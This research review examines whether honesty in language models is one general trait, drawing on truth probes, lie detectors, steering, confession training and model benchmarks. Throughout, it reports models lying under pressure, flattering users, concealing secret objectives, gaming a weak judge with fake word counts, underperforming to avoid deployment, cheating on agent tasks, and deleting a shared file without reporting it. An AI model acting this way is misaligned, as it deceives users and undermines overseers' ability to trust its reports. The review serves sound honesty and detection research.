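Researchers usually check whether a model uses one representation of truth everywhere by training a probe in one domain and testing it in another. Success is weak evidence if the domains share a cue more superficial than truth. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly identified lies about science and history. But every prompt for a lie opened with the same text about playing a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions.

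Wording does not explain all of the transfer between domains. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. After training on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, these probes classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with 97 percent accuracy. A classifier given only the wording reached 49 percent. That difference is hard to explain unless the model represents truth similarly for numbers and vocabulary.

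In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of cases, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. They collected five kinds of true and false statements.

| Kind of truth | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c |
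| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

A probe trained on any one of these kinds also worked well on the others. For example, one trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical statements. This is good evidence that the model represents quite different kinds of truth in a partly shared way.

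Ying and colleagues got a different result for sycophantic lies. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with an introduction from a supposed expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who stated an answer. In a sycophantic lie, the model switched from its original answer to the expert's. In the honest comparison, the expert preferred the model's original answer. The model agreed with the expert in both cases, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting agreement. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

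The probes scored about as badly on "expectation-inverted" lies. In this test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted its true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. This is an odd definition of lying, and a probe that measured literal truth perfectly would rank every pair backwards. Failure on this test is therefore poor evidence against a shared representation of truth, though a score near 0.5 suggests that the instruction disturbed whatever the probes were measuring.

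When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains, it worked well on each one. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one domain fail to find it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other models. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on other datasets, and adding more datasets to the training raised the scores for Qwen2-7B by about 30 points out of 100.

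But a probe can work in every domain even if the model doesn't use a single signal across all of them. Suppose one signal rises when the model states a falsehood about the world, and an unrelated signal rises when it gives in to a user. A probe that adds the two will catch both kinds of lie, although the model never combines them. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also removed the general directions from the activations, trained new probes on what was left, and found directions that worked in only one domain. Other directions worked in some domains but not in others. They conclude that general, partly shared and domain-specific representations of truth coexist, which is the "spectrum" in the paper's title.

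Whether two directions count as separate also depends on how one measures the angle between them. Ying and colleagues used a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to the ways in which activations actually vary:

similarity = *a*ᵀΣ*b* ÷ √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the directions of two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. The 98 percent figure is not very surprising, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe ranks those data almost perfectly, another probe with closely matching scores must rank them well too.

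Ordinary cosine similarity was close to zero for most pairs of domains, even definitional and empirical truth, between which transfer was nearly perfect. Two almost perpendicular directions in a model may therefore still be closely related, including those reported in the preliminary evidence that misaligned models represent harmful behavior and self-assessment separately.

### Why sycophancy stands apart

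Sycophancy was more closely related to other kinds of falsehood before the models became chat assistants. Ying and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model, which has only learned to predict text. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but the ethical one) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat model. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

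This is suggestive because the training that produces a chat model often rewards answers that people like, which may teach the model to treat agreeing with a user as different from stating a falsehood. But the comparison covers all the training between the base and chat models, so it can't show that rewarding approval caused the gap. In two Qwen models, the gap appeared only when the researchers constrained their probes more strongly. A score of 0.74 is already fairly weak, so training widened an existing separation.

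The low scores may also have causes other than separate representations. If a physics professor insists that the answer is D, the model may come to represent D as true, in which case agreeing isn't a lie. The model was more likely to switch when it had been less confident, as an honest listener would be. But a probe trained on the sycophantic cases themselves scored above 0.95, so the model's activations do differ depending on whether it gives up its original answer or keeps it.

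The difficulty of the questions could matter too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared simple facts, such as which country Paris is in, with arithmetic and with statements that required counting. Probes could read truth in early or middle layers for simple facts, but only in later layers for arithmetic and most of the counting tasks. They also transferred less well as the number of steps grew. Ying and colleagues' sycophancy questions came from subjects such as college physics, while most of their true and false statements were simple, so some of the failure may reflect the difference between recalling and calculating. That difference is less likely to explain the gap between base and chat models, because both faced questions from the same subjects.

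Sycophancy may have more than one representation inside the model. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, trained probes on five sycophancy datasets and five deception datasets. The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. The deception datasets did not split this way. Transfer between the sycophancy clusters improved when they described activations by their position along a few directions that separate sycophantic characters from blunt ones. Combining sycophantic and deceptive characters into one set of directions also helped probes transfer between the two behaviors.

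This is consistent with a model having several sycophantic habits that share some element with deception. The evidence is limited, though, because Mahadik and Skapars used two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and each sycophancy test set had between 22 and 40 examples. Three of the five sycophancy datasets came from the same benchmark, so the clusters may partly reflect how the datasets were built. Mahadik and Skapars leave this possibility open.

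### Lies that a detector has never seen

Ying and colleagues' joint probe was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on. A single general signal should also help with new kinds of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this with lies from 12 settings, including false statements under pressure, deliberate underperformance and invented explanations for an answer. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to judge whether they had lied, training on half the kinds of lie and testing on the other half. On the kinds used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

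Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability recognized deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help with unfamiliar kinds either. This is evidence against an easily found general signal, but a detector can reach 0.95 by learning the style of each setting, so its training does little to favor a deeper signal.

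Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that some of the supposed lies weren't lies. A model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs in that role, and a model that agrees with a user may do so by reflex, without planning to mislead. Agreement by reflex is closer to truth-indifference than to lying, so a lie detector may have nothing to detect. The labels were uncertain for the same reason. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed.

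Probes on activations have a similar problem. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes for deception on ten datasets. A standard probe averaged 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, though that figure is inflated because the choice was made after seeing the results. Probes trained separately on each dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception in nearly every dataset, but no single direction they tried was enough to detect it in all of them.

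Wording is a particular problem when a model lies about what it knows, because "I do not know the answer" is the same sentence whether or not it's true. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found that directions taken from deceptive characters mostly responded to the words of such a denial. They then built a "knowledge direction" by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated false denials from identically worded honest ones in two models, narrowly in a third and not at all in a fourth.

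This is some evidence that the shopping assistant could represent its own ignorance when its table doesn't mention a feature. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment tested the opposite case, in which a model hides knowledge it has.

### What the model's answers depend on

Testing whether information affects a model's output requires an intervention, because a probe can show only that the information is present. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama along their truth directions on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain widened the gap by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5 percent more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction narrowed the gap by 0.07.

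One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a sum of local signals, and only the local ones influence answers. If so, shop training could stop the signal for product features from influencing answers while the model's medical answers still followed their own signal. But the effects were small, and testing on factual questions favors directions learned from facts. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one on this test, though the test doesn't show how that direction would affect a sycophantic answer.

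A direction that detects dishonesty well is not necessarily the one that produces it. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told under instruction with lies it told without instruction because a scenario gave it a reason to. The directions for the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, far above chance, so they partly overlapped. Probes worked best on the words of the reply. Steering worked best with directions taken from the end of the prompt, where a probe could hardly detect uninstructed deception (53 percent accuracy).

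The strongest evidence for a general representation that affects what a model says comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B had made a mistake at work, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asked about it. Some prompts told the model to report truthfully and others told it to deflect. The researchers used the difference in activations between the two sets of prompts to find an "honesty direction". Whenever the model's activations fell on the dishonest side of a boundary, they pushed them well over to the honest side.

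Herbster and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, and its honesty score on MASK fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Steering the fine-tuned model with the honesty direction from the original model raised the score to 79.4 percent. They infer that fine-tuning changed the model's behavior but left the honesty direction largely in place.

However, the same steering also raised the original model's score to 81.2 percent, from 53.6 percent in a separate run. It appears to make any version of the model more honest, so its success doesn't show that the financial training reduced honesty by shifting the model along this direction. The experiment also had no matched control, so fine-tuning itself could have caused some of the initial 10-point drop.

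The steering also lowered the original model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam by about 16 points, and a less capable model may give vaguer answers, which MASK doesn't count as lies. But a gentler version lowered the exam score by only about 3 points and still raised the fine-tuned model's honesty to 74.6 percent, so lost ability probably explains little of the gain. Steering was less effective against other misbehavior. With the stronger version, misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 40.7 to 24.2 percent, while the original model had given none.

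This result and Ying and colleagues' finding that a general direction steers badly can both hold, because the two directions represent different things. Ying and colleagues' direction separates true statements from false ones, while Herbster and colleagues' separates a model disclosing what it knows from one hiding it. A direction learned from workplace confessions also affected factual claims under pressure and bluffing in a social deduction game, so a tendency to disclose may be shared across domains even where the representation of truth isn't. If training in the shop weakened that tendency, the assistant's medical answers could become less honest even if it represented truth about phones and truth about medicines entirely separately.

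## Whether training for honesty spreads

If honesty is a single trait, an assistant that learns to be honest about phones should become more honest about medicines too. Researchers have tried to train assistants both to avoid misleading people and to admit it afterwards when they have. An assistant that learns only the second behavior might oversell a phone and then admit it if the customer asks whether the claim was true, which helps only the customers who think to ask.

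### Learning to admit mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes, using four-message dialogues. A user asks a school-level question, such as what to call the death of cells from injury or disease, and the assistant answers correctly ("Necrosis") or falsely ("Apoptosis"). The user then asks whether that answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Each of the 385 questions appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, for 770 examples in total. The training covered both of the assistant's messages, so the model learned to give false answers as well as to admit them.

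The researchers then gave the model tasks of 20 to 150 turns, with a secret objective in the prompt and an instruction to keep it confidential. In one task, the model booked flights for conference visitors and had to choose American Airlines every time, although its fares were far higher. In another, it posed as a tutor and tried to get the user's email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a secret objective.

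The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. Replies were scored with F1, which is 1 only if a model admits every secret objective and never claims one it doesn't have. Honesty training on quiz answers raised the score from 0 to 0.98. After training, follow-up questions drew out between 28 and 100 percent of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model.

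The objective was in the prompt, though, so the model only had to report something it could read. It might not be able to report an aim it had picked up in training. Some of the apparent honesty may also be disobedience, because confessing meant ignoring the instruction to keep quiet, and the training had made the model less obedient in general. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, the model followed the developer 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent.

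Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that disobedience isn't the whole explanation. They chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. One version of the training data labeled answers as true or false according to the facts, and the other according to what the model believed. Honesty about secret objectives mostly disappeared with the factual labels and largely came back with the belief-based ones. Both versions taught the same initial answers, so any loss of obedience should have been similar. The training seems to have spread a habit of reporting what the model takes to be true, which is the opposite of truth-indifference.

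### Borrowed errors and the model's own

A drawback of this method is that it teaches a model to get things wrong. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 already makes. They asked it each question in a hard multiple-choice exam ten times and kept the questions it got right 40 to 80 percent of the time. They then trained one copy to confess to its own wrong answers and another to confess to wrong options it had never chosen.

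The change did protect accuracy. On factual questions that the original model had answered correctly, the copy trained on borrowed errors was wrong 48 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the copy trained on its own errors. When asked again, the original model was wrong 9 percent of the time, presumably because its answers vary between attempts.

But most of the spread disappeared too. In one test, a prompt told the model to argue for a given answer and conceal any mistake. The copy trained on borrowed errors still confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the other copy, the gap was 5 points, no better than for the original model. The two copies differed even more when the researchers asked about secret objectives.

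Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for why the honesty training spread so little, and found support for neither. Training the model to confess mistakes it made only 13 percent of the time produced about as little spread as training it to confess mistakes it made 65 percent of the time. This counts against the explanation that the model believed its mistakes and so learned nothing about honesty by confessing them. Both copies of the model also rejected other people's wrong answers 89 percent of the time, which counts against the explanation that the model had only learned to reject its own answers.

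Li and colleagues had offered an explanation for their own results that fits these better. When they trained GPT-4.1 only to give false answers, without the confessions, its accuracy at judging whether an answer was true fell from 99 to 72 percent, where guessing would get 50. Confession training has to overcome that damage, which may take a larger change to the model and so affect more of its behavior. A model trained on its own mistakes has learned no new dishonesty, so there is less to overcome. Training away from honesty may also spread less when it uses the model's own mistakes, since the wrong guesses about authors in *models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* were the model's own and had little effect elsewhere.

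This is still a guess. Both studies of confession used GPT-4.1, whose weights are not public, and Chaurasia and colleagues trained most versions only once. They suspect that a habit of reporting what the model believes carries over, which is compatible with the other explanation.

Learning to recognize one's own lies seems to generalize less well. In a study by Hopkins and colleagues, which Anthropic published, the detectors did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of lie, even though the researchers had used the models' own lies to avoid teaching the detectors the wrong features.

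### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI has tried reinforcement learning instead of imitation. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model answers a request and then writes a confession that lists what a good answer should have done and whether its own answer did it. The confession's reward depends only on its honesty, and admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward for the answer.

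Their argument resembles Bottman and Oblomkov's condition for bluffing. If a false denial fools the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. This should usually hold, because checking one fault the model has pointed out is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

In one experiment, the model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its real length, and the judge became worse at noticing failures. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. So a model can become better at confessing while its answers become more misleading. This is unsurprising because the rewards were separate, and the confession reward did not discourage the cheating itself.

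Confession training also helped on tasks that weren't used in training. On most of these, a model that had misbehaved became more likely to identify the misbehavior as a failure. The exception was a test where a high score would stop the developers from deploying the model, which gave it a reason to underperform. On that test, the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit why. This suggests that it is easier to train a model to admit what it did than to admit its motive, though most of these cases were borderline.

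### Rewarding good conduct in one domain

The best evidence that training for honest answers can spread comes from another OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). It compared two models whose training differed only in the last 5 percent of the data. For one model, that 5 percent was health conversations in which it was rewarded for beneficial behavior, which includes being truthful and expressing uncertainty.

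Training on the health conversations raised scores on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and the average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the gains were statistically significant, as was one decline. The score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 59.5 to 66.3, and the score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6 to 40.

Another control used conversations from many domains. Rewarding good conduct in them significantly improved scores on seven of ten tests, while rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations significantly improved none. The gains therefore depended on what was rewarded, not just on the topics. Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't report this control for the health-only training.

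The model trained on many domains also refused more often than its control, in 23.9 percent of replies on these tests compared with 13.2 percent. A model that refuses to answer can't mislead anyone, which could make it look more honest. But when the researchers kept only the cases where neither model refused, the model trained on many domains still did better than its control on 19 of 20 tests.

The study can't show which trait spread, because the reward in the many-domain training covered fifteen, including fairness, caution and openness to correction. A more cautious model might cheat less without being more honest. Rewarding truthfulness alone would settle this.

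The researchers also fine-tuned the many-domain model on bad medical advice. Its scores on two health tests fell by 0.31 and 0.21, not much less than the 0.35 and 0.30 lost by a model that had had no RL. The damage spread less to three broader tests, where the many-domain model lost between 0.07 and 0.16 and the other model lost between 0.27 and 0.46. Ordinary RL might give the same protection, since the comparison model had no RL of any kind.

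A similar split between local and broad effects appeared when Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model to repair it. Training on correct health advice removed the broad misalignment almost as well as training on secure code did, but the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

Training on health advice seems to have suppressed the broader misbehavior more than the bad code it had spread from. If a single trait had controlled both, they should have improved about equally. For the shopping assistant, honest medical examples might likewise restore its medical answers while it went on overselling phones. A good score on a general honesty test would then be poor evidence that the developers had fixed the overselling.

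All of these methods need a way to tell honest answers from dishonest ones. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that using a lie detector for this can produce either honesty or evasion of the detector, depending on the conditions.

### Admitting uncertainty

An assistant could also become more honest by declining to answer when it lacks the information. Studies differ on whether that habit spreads. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used RL to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. The refusals carried over to subjects outside the training, but the model became slightly less accurate on answerable questions about world knowledge. *UCPO* (2026) found that training models to express uncertainty carried over to a set of multiple-choice questions that they should decline to answer.

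*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) reported less encouraging results. Models that had learned by imitation to abstain on questions involving time abstained somewhat better on other questions, but RL made them overconfident. The paper concludes that the ability to abstain is hard to generalize.

These findings may not apply to tasks where bluffing earns the most reward. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) reviews six studies of this kind, including *Abstain-R1*, and notes that all of them used tasks where a program could check whether the model should have answered. A reward based on that check gives a model little reason to bluff.

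Instead of refusing, a model can say how confident it is. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

error = Σ<sub>k</sub> (*n<sub>k</sub>*/*N*) × |accuracy<sub>k</sub> − confidence<sub>k</sub>|

Here *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of answers in group *k* and *N* is the total. A model that reports 60 percent confidence in every answer and is right 60 percent of the time has an error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

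*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models to state better confidence levels reduced the error in their stated confidence from 34 to 14 points on the kinds of question used in training and from 47 to 25 on others. On the other questions, the overall level of confidence improved, but the models became worse at giving their right answers more confidence than their wrong ones, with the AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.61. RL that directly rewards telling right answers from wrong ones helped with this.

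*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on coding problems, models trained to state their confidence mostly gave the same few values whether their answers were right or wrong. A model that is equally modest about every answer is less misleading than one that is always certain, but its stated confidence still doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

### Whether owning up prevents misleading

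After Li and colleagues trained a model to confess, it owned up more often but still misled people just as much. It pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before and was no easier for a monitor to catch. This isn't a clean test, because the model's training also taught it to give false answers. The copy that Chaurasia and colleagues trained on its own errors avoids that problem, but its factual accuracy didn't improve either. Similarly, when Wei and colleagues trained prosecutors to recognize fabricated evidence, the training hardly reduced their misconduct.

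*Split Personality Training* (2026) deliberately separates honest reporting from answering. It puts an honest reviewer in a small set of extra weights that the developers switch off while the model answers, so the reviewer can report on the answers but can't affect them. This is useful for auditing, but a customer would still see a misleading answer before the reviewer reported on it.

There is more evidence of influence in the other direction. *Split Personality Training* cites work at Anthropic in which training models to be more honest in ordinary conversation could make them better at reporting on themselves. The fall from 99 to 72 percent in Li and colleagues' experiment shows a similar but harmful effect, since learning to give false answers made the model less reliable when asked about those answers. However, both the training and the test used school-level questions, so the effect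 spread from one behavior to another within the same kind of subject.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, come closest to showing that training a model to admit deception can make its ordinary answers more honest. They took two Qwen models that often give false answers on politically sensitive subjects and fine-tuned them on honesty data about other subjects. In some of the data, the assistant answers honestly although its prompt encourages deception, and in the rest it admits to having deceived the user earlier.

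Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model revealed 73 percent of the true facts, up from 26 percent. None of those facts were in the training data, so the model must already have known them. But the researchers ran this test only with the training version that had done best in preliminary trials, so the result doesn't show that confessions alone would have worked. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the models more truthful, though less so, which suggests that part of the gain came from disrupting the censorship rather than teaching honesty.

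## What released models show

Comparing released models is another way to test whether honesty is one trait. If it is, models should rank in roughly the same order on tests of lying under pressure, flattery, fabrication and cheating. Similar rankings wouldn't prove that honesty is one trait, because a careful developer may have trained against each fault separately. But clearly different rankings on reliable tests would be evidence against it.

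### Size, accuracy and lying

Ren and colleagues compared the training computation of 27 models from five families with their accuracy and with their honesty on MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Models trained with more computation tended to know more but also to lie more. Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 for rankings in opposite orders to 1 for rankings in the same order, was 0.873 between computation and accuracy and −0.599 between computation and honesty.

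Some of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. In most kinds of MASK case, a lie requires a stable belief, so roughly

share of lies = share of cases with a stable belief × share of those cases in which it lies

Suppose a small model has stable beliefs in 60 percent of cases and lies in half of those, while a large one has them in 90 percent and lies in 40 percent of those. The small model lies in 30 percent of all cases and the large one in 36 percent, so the large one looks less honest even though it lies less often when it has a stable belief. But *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, a post introducing the benchmark, reports that other versions of the honesty score gave slightly weaker correlations that were still negative, so the scoring is probably not the whole explanation.

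Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty largely to design decisions and fine-tuning. Later results support this. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3 without extended reasoning and 82.1 with it. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 95.3 with reasoning. By October 2026, scores ranged from about 42 to 96, so frequent lying is not inevitable in large models.

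MASK doesn't count a reply as a lie if it is evasive or if the model has no belief on the question. These cases make up roughly 25 to 35 percent of replies and raise these scores. The leaderboard may also favor newer models, because contributors wrote the pressure prompts to defeat seven models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Sycophancy shows no similar relation to size in small models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters and found sycophancy rates between 12 and 100 percent when the models weren't playing a character. Those rates had a rank correlation of only about 0.02 with model size. However, the prompts were requests to agree with opinions, many of them about ethics or personal choices, so a model could agree without saying anything it took to be false.

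### Wrong answers without any pressure

MASK gives models a reason to lie, whereas *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests for deception on harmless logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists which of several invented people can contact each other, and the task is to work out whether one person can reach another through the rest. Adding people makes the puzzle harder.

They gave 16 models two scores. The "deceptive intention" score compares accuracy on equally hard puzzles with different answers:

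intention = log(share correct when a route exists ÷ share correct when none exists)

If a model is right 90 percent of the time when a route exists and 45 percent of the time when it doesn't, its score is log 2, or about 0.69. Equal accuracy gives a score of zero. Wu and colleagues also ask each question in reverse, so that a preference for the word "yes" cancels out. The "deceptive behavior" score is how often a model gets a hard puzzle wrong but, in the same conversation, correctly answers an easier question that depends on the same fact.

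For most models, the two scores rose together as the puzzles got harder, and more capable models didn't always do better. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone proves deception, but they consider high values on both strong evidence of it.

A model with no hidden objective could also produce this pattern by using a shortcut. Suppose it can follow short chains of contacts but assumes that long ones are unbroken. It will mostly go wrong when a link is missing, which raises the intention score, and it will answer the easier question correctly, which raises the behavior score. If it knows it hasn't checked the long chain, its confident answer is closer to truth-indifference than to lying. Since both scores come from the same puzzles, their correlation doesn't show that the same models would flatter users or invent facts.

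### Cheating by current models

The most recent comparison covers cheating by agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives results for 20 models on 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further scores from the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
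|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order of neighboring models is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

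Some of this cheating involves no false claim. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. Deleting the file was reckless, and not reporting it was perhaps dishonest, but this is little evidence about whether the agent's claims depend on what it believes.

The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That may be right, but it assumes that cheating generalizes across settings, which a table of cheating rates can't establish.

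Cheating also depends heavily on the situation. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that all but one of 22 models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that strict instructions against cheating cut the overall rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Four models cheated more under some of the anti-cheating prompts, so a ranking of models made with one prompt may not hold with another.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. This carryover happened without any change to the weights, so even a large difference in behavior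 between two agents may not reflect a difference in training.

### Whether the rankings agree

Few models appear in several of these tests, so most comparisons have to be between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have models in three of the tests. The table gives the reported rates of lying or cheating. The second row comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates.

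| Test | OpenAI models | Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|
| Lying under pressure, early 2025 (Ren and colleagues) | 43.5, 44.5 and 48.6% | 26.6 and 33.4% |
| Cheating on cybersecurity tasks, July 2026 (AISI) | 11.4, 12.6 and 14.1% | 7.8 and 9.1% |
| Cheating on ordinary tasks, December 2026 (Gray Swan) | 0.8 and 1.1% | 4.1, 4.1 and 14.1% |

Anthropic's models did better in the first two rows and OpenAI's did better in the third, but no model appears in more than one row. The reversal could mean the tests measure different habits, or only that OpenAI's training improved in the meantime.

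Comparing the same model's scores on different tests is more direct, but very few models have scores to compare. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs on Gray Swan's tracker and scored 17.0 percent on its sycophancy test. One model isn't enough to tell whether models rank similarly on both tests, and similar percentages on different tests don't mean similar levels of dishonesty.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest lie rate of the ten models in Ren and colleagues' published table. It had also seemed the most truthful agent in the AI Village, a project in which several models work on shared goals. But AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* found that when the agents emailed charities to promote a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented much the same endorsements as Claude Haiku 4.5, a less reliable model. For this one model in this one project, a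 good record in other work didn't predict honesty in promotion, which is what one would expect if honesty consists of several habits.

Even a much larger comparison would face three problems. The first is that developers differ in many choices at once. A company that trains its models hard against lying may also train them hard against flattery, and they will then score well on both even if the two habits are unrelated inside the model.

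Models from one developer also share data, methods and sometimes weights, so they aren't independent evidence. Survey statisticians use a formula for this:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of models, *m* is the number per family and ρ is the correlation between scores within a family. If ρ were 0.5, the 27 models from five families in the MASK comparison would count as about 8 independent models. The formula is for averages, so it is only a rough guide to how much to trust a correlation.

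Finally, general ability affects every score, though not always in the same direction. A stronger model has more stable beliefs to contradict on MASK, but it may also cheat less because it can do the task properly. Ability could therefore make separate habits appear linked, or hide a real link between them. AISI found no clear relation between ability and cheating in its five models.

### Models trained to misstate one subject

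Some developers have trained models to give misleading answers about a single subject, for reasons unrelated to honesty in general. If truth-indifference or lying generalizes widely, these models should be less honest about other subjects too.

Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax models often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods when asked about subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions on 12 such subjects, selected the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 for testing. The models occasionally answered correctly even without honesty training.

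The censored models could also recognize their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues asked them to classify their own replies as true or false, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Probes trained on truthfulness data from unrelated subjects were about as accurate. Political censorship in training apparently hadn't given the models an entirely separate representation of truth for censored subjects. Their answers on those subjects no longer matched the representation they had, and a mismatch limited to those subjects could leave other answers unaffected.

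However, all 90 questions were about censored subjects, so the results can't show whether the models were less honest on other subjects. MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, provides an indirect check. DeepSeek-R1-0528, one of the models in the study, scored 53.0 on the Scale Labs leaderboard, compared with 51.9 for Llama 3.3 70B, 55.9 for an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 60.1 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek's model therefore isn't unusually dishonest under pressure compared with these three American models. But it might have scored higher without the censorship, and testing that would require a version of the same model trained without it.

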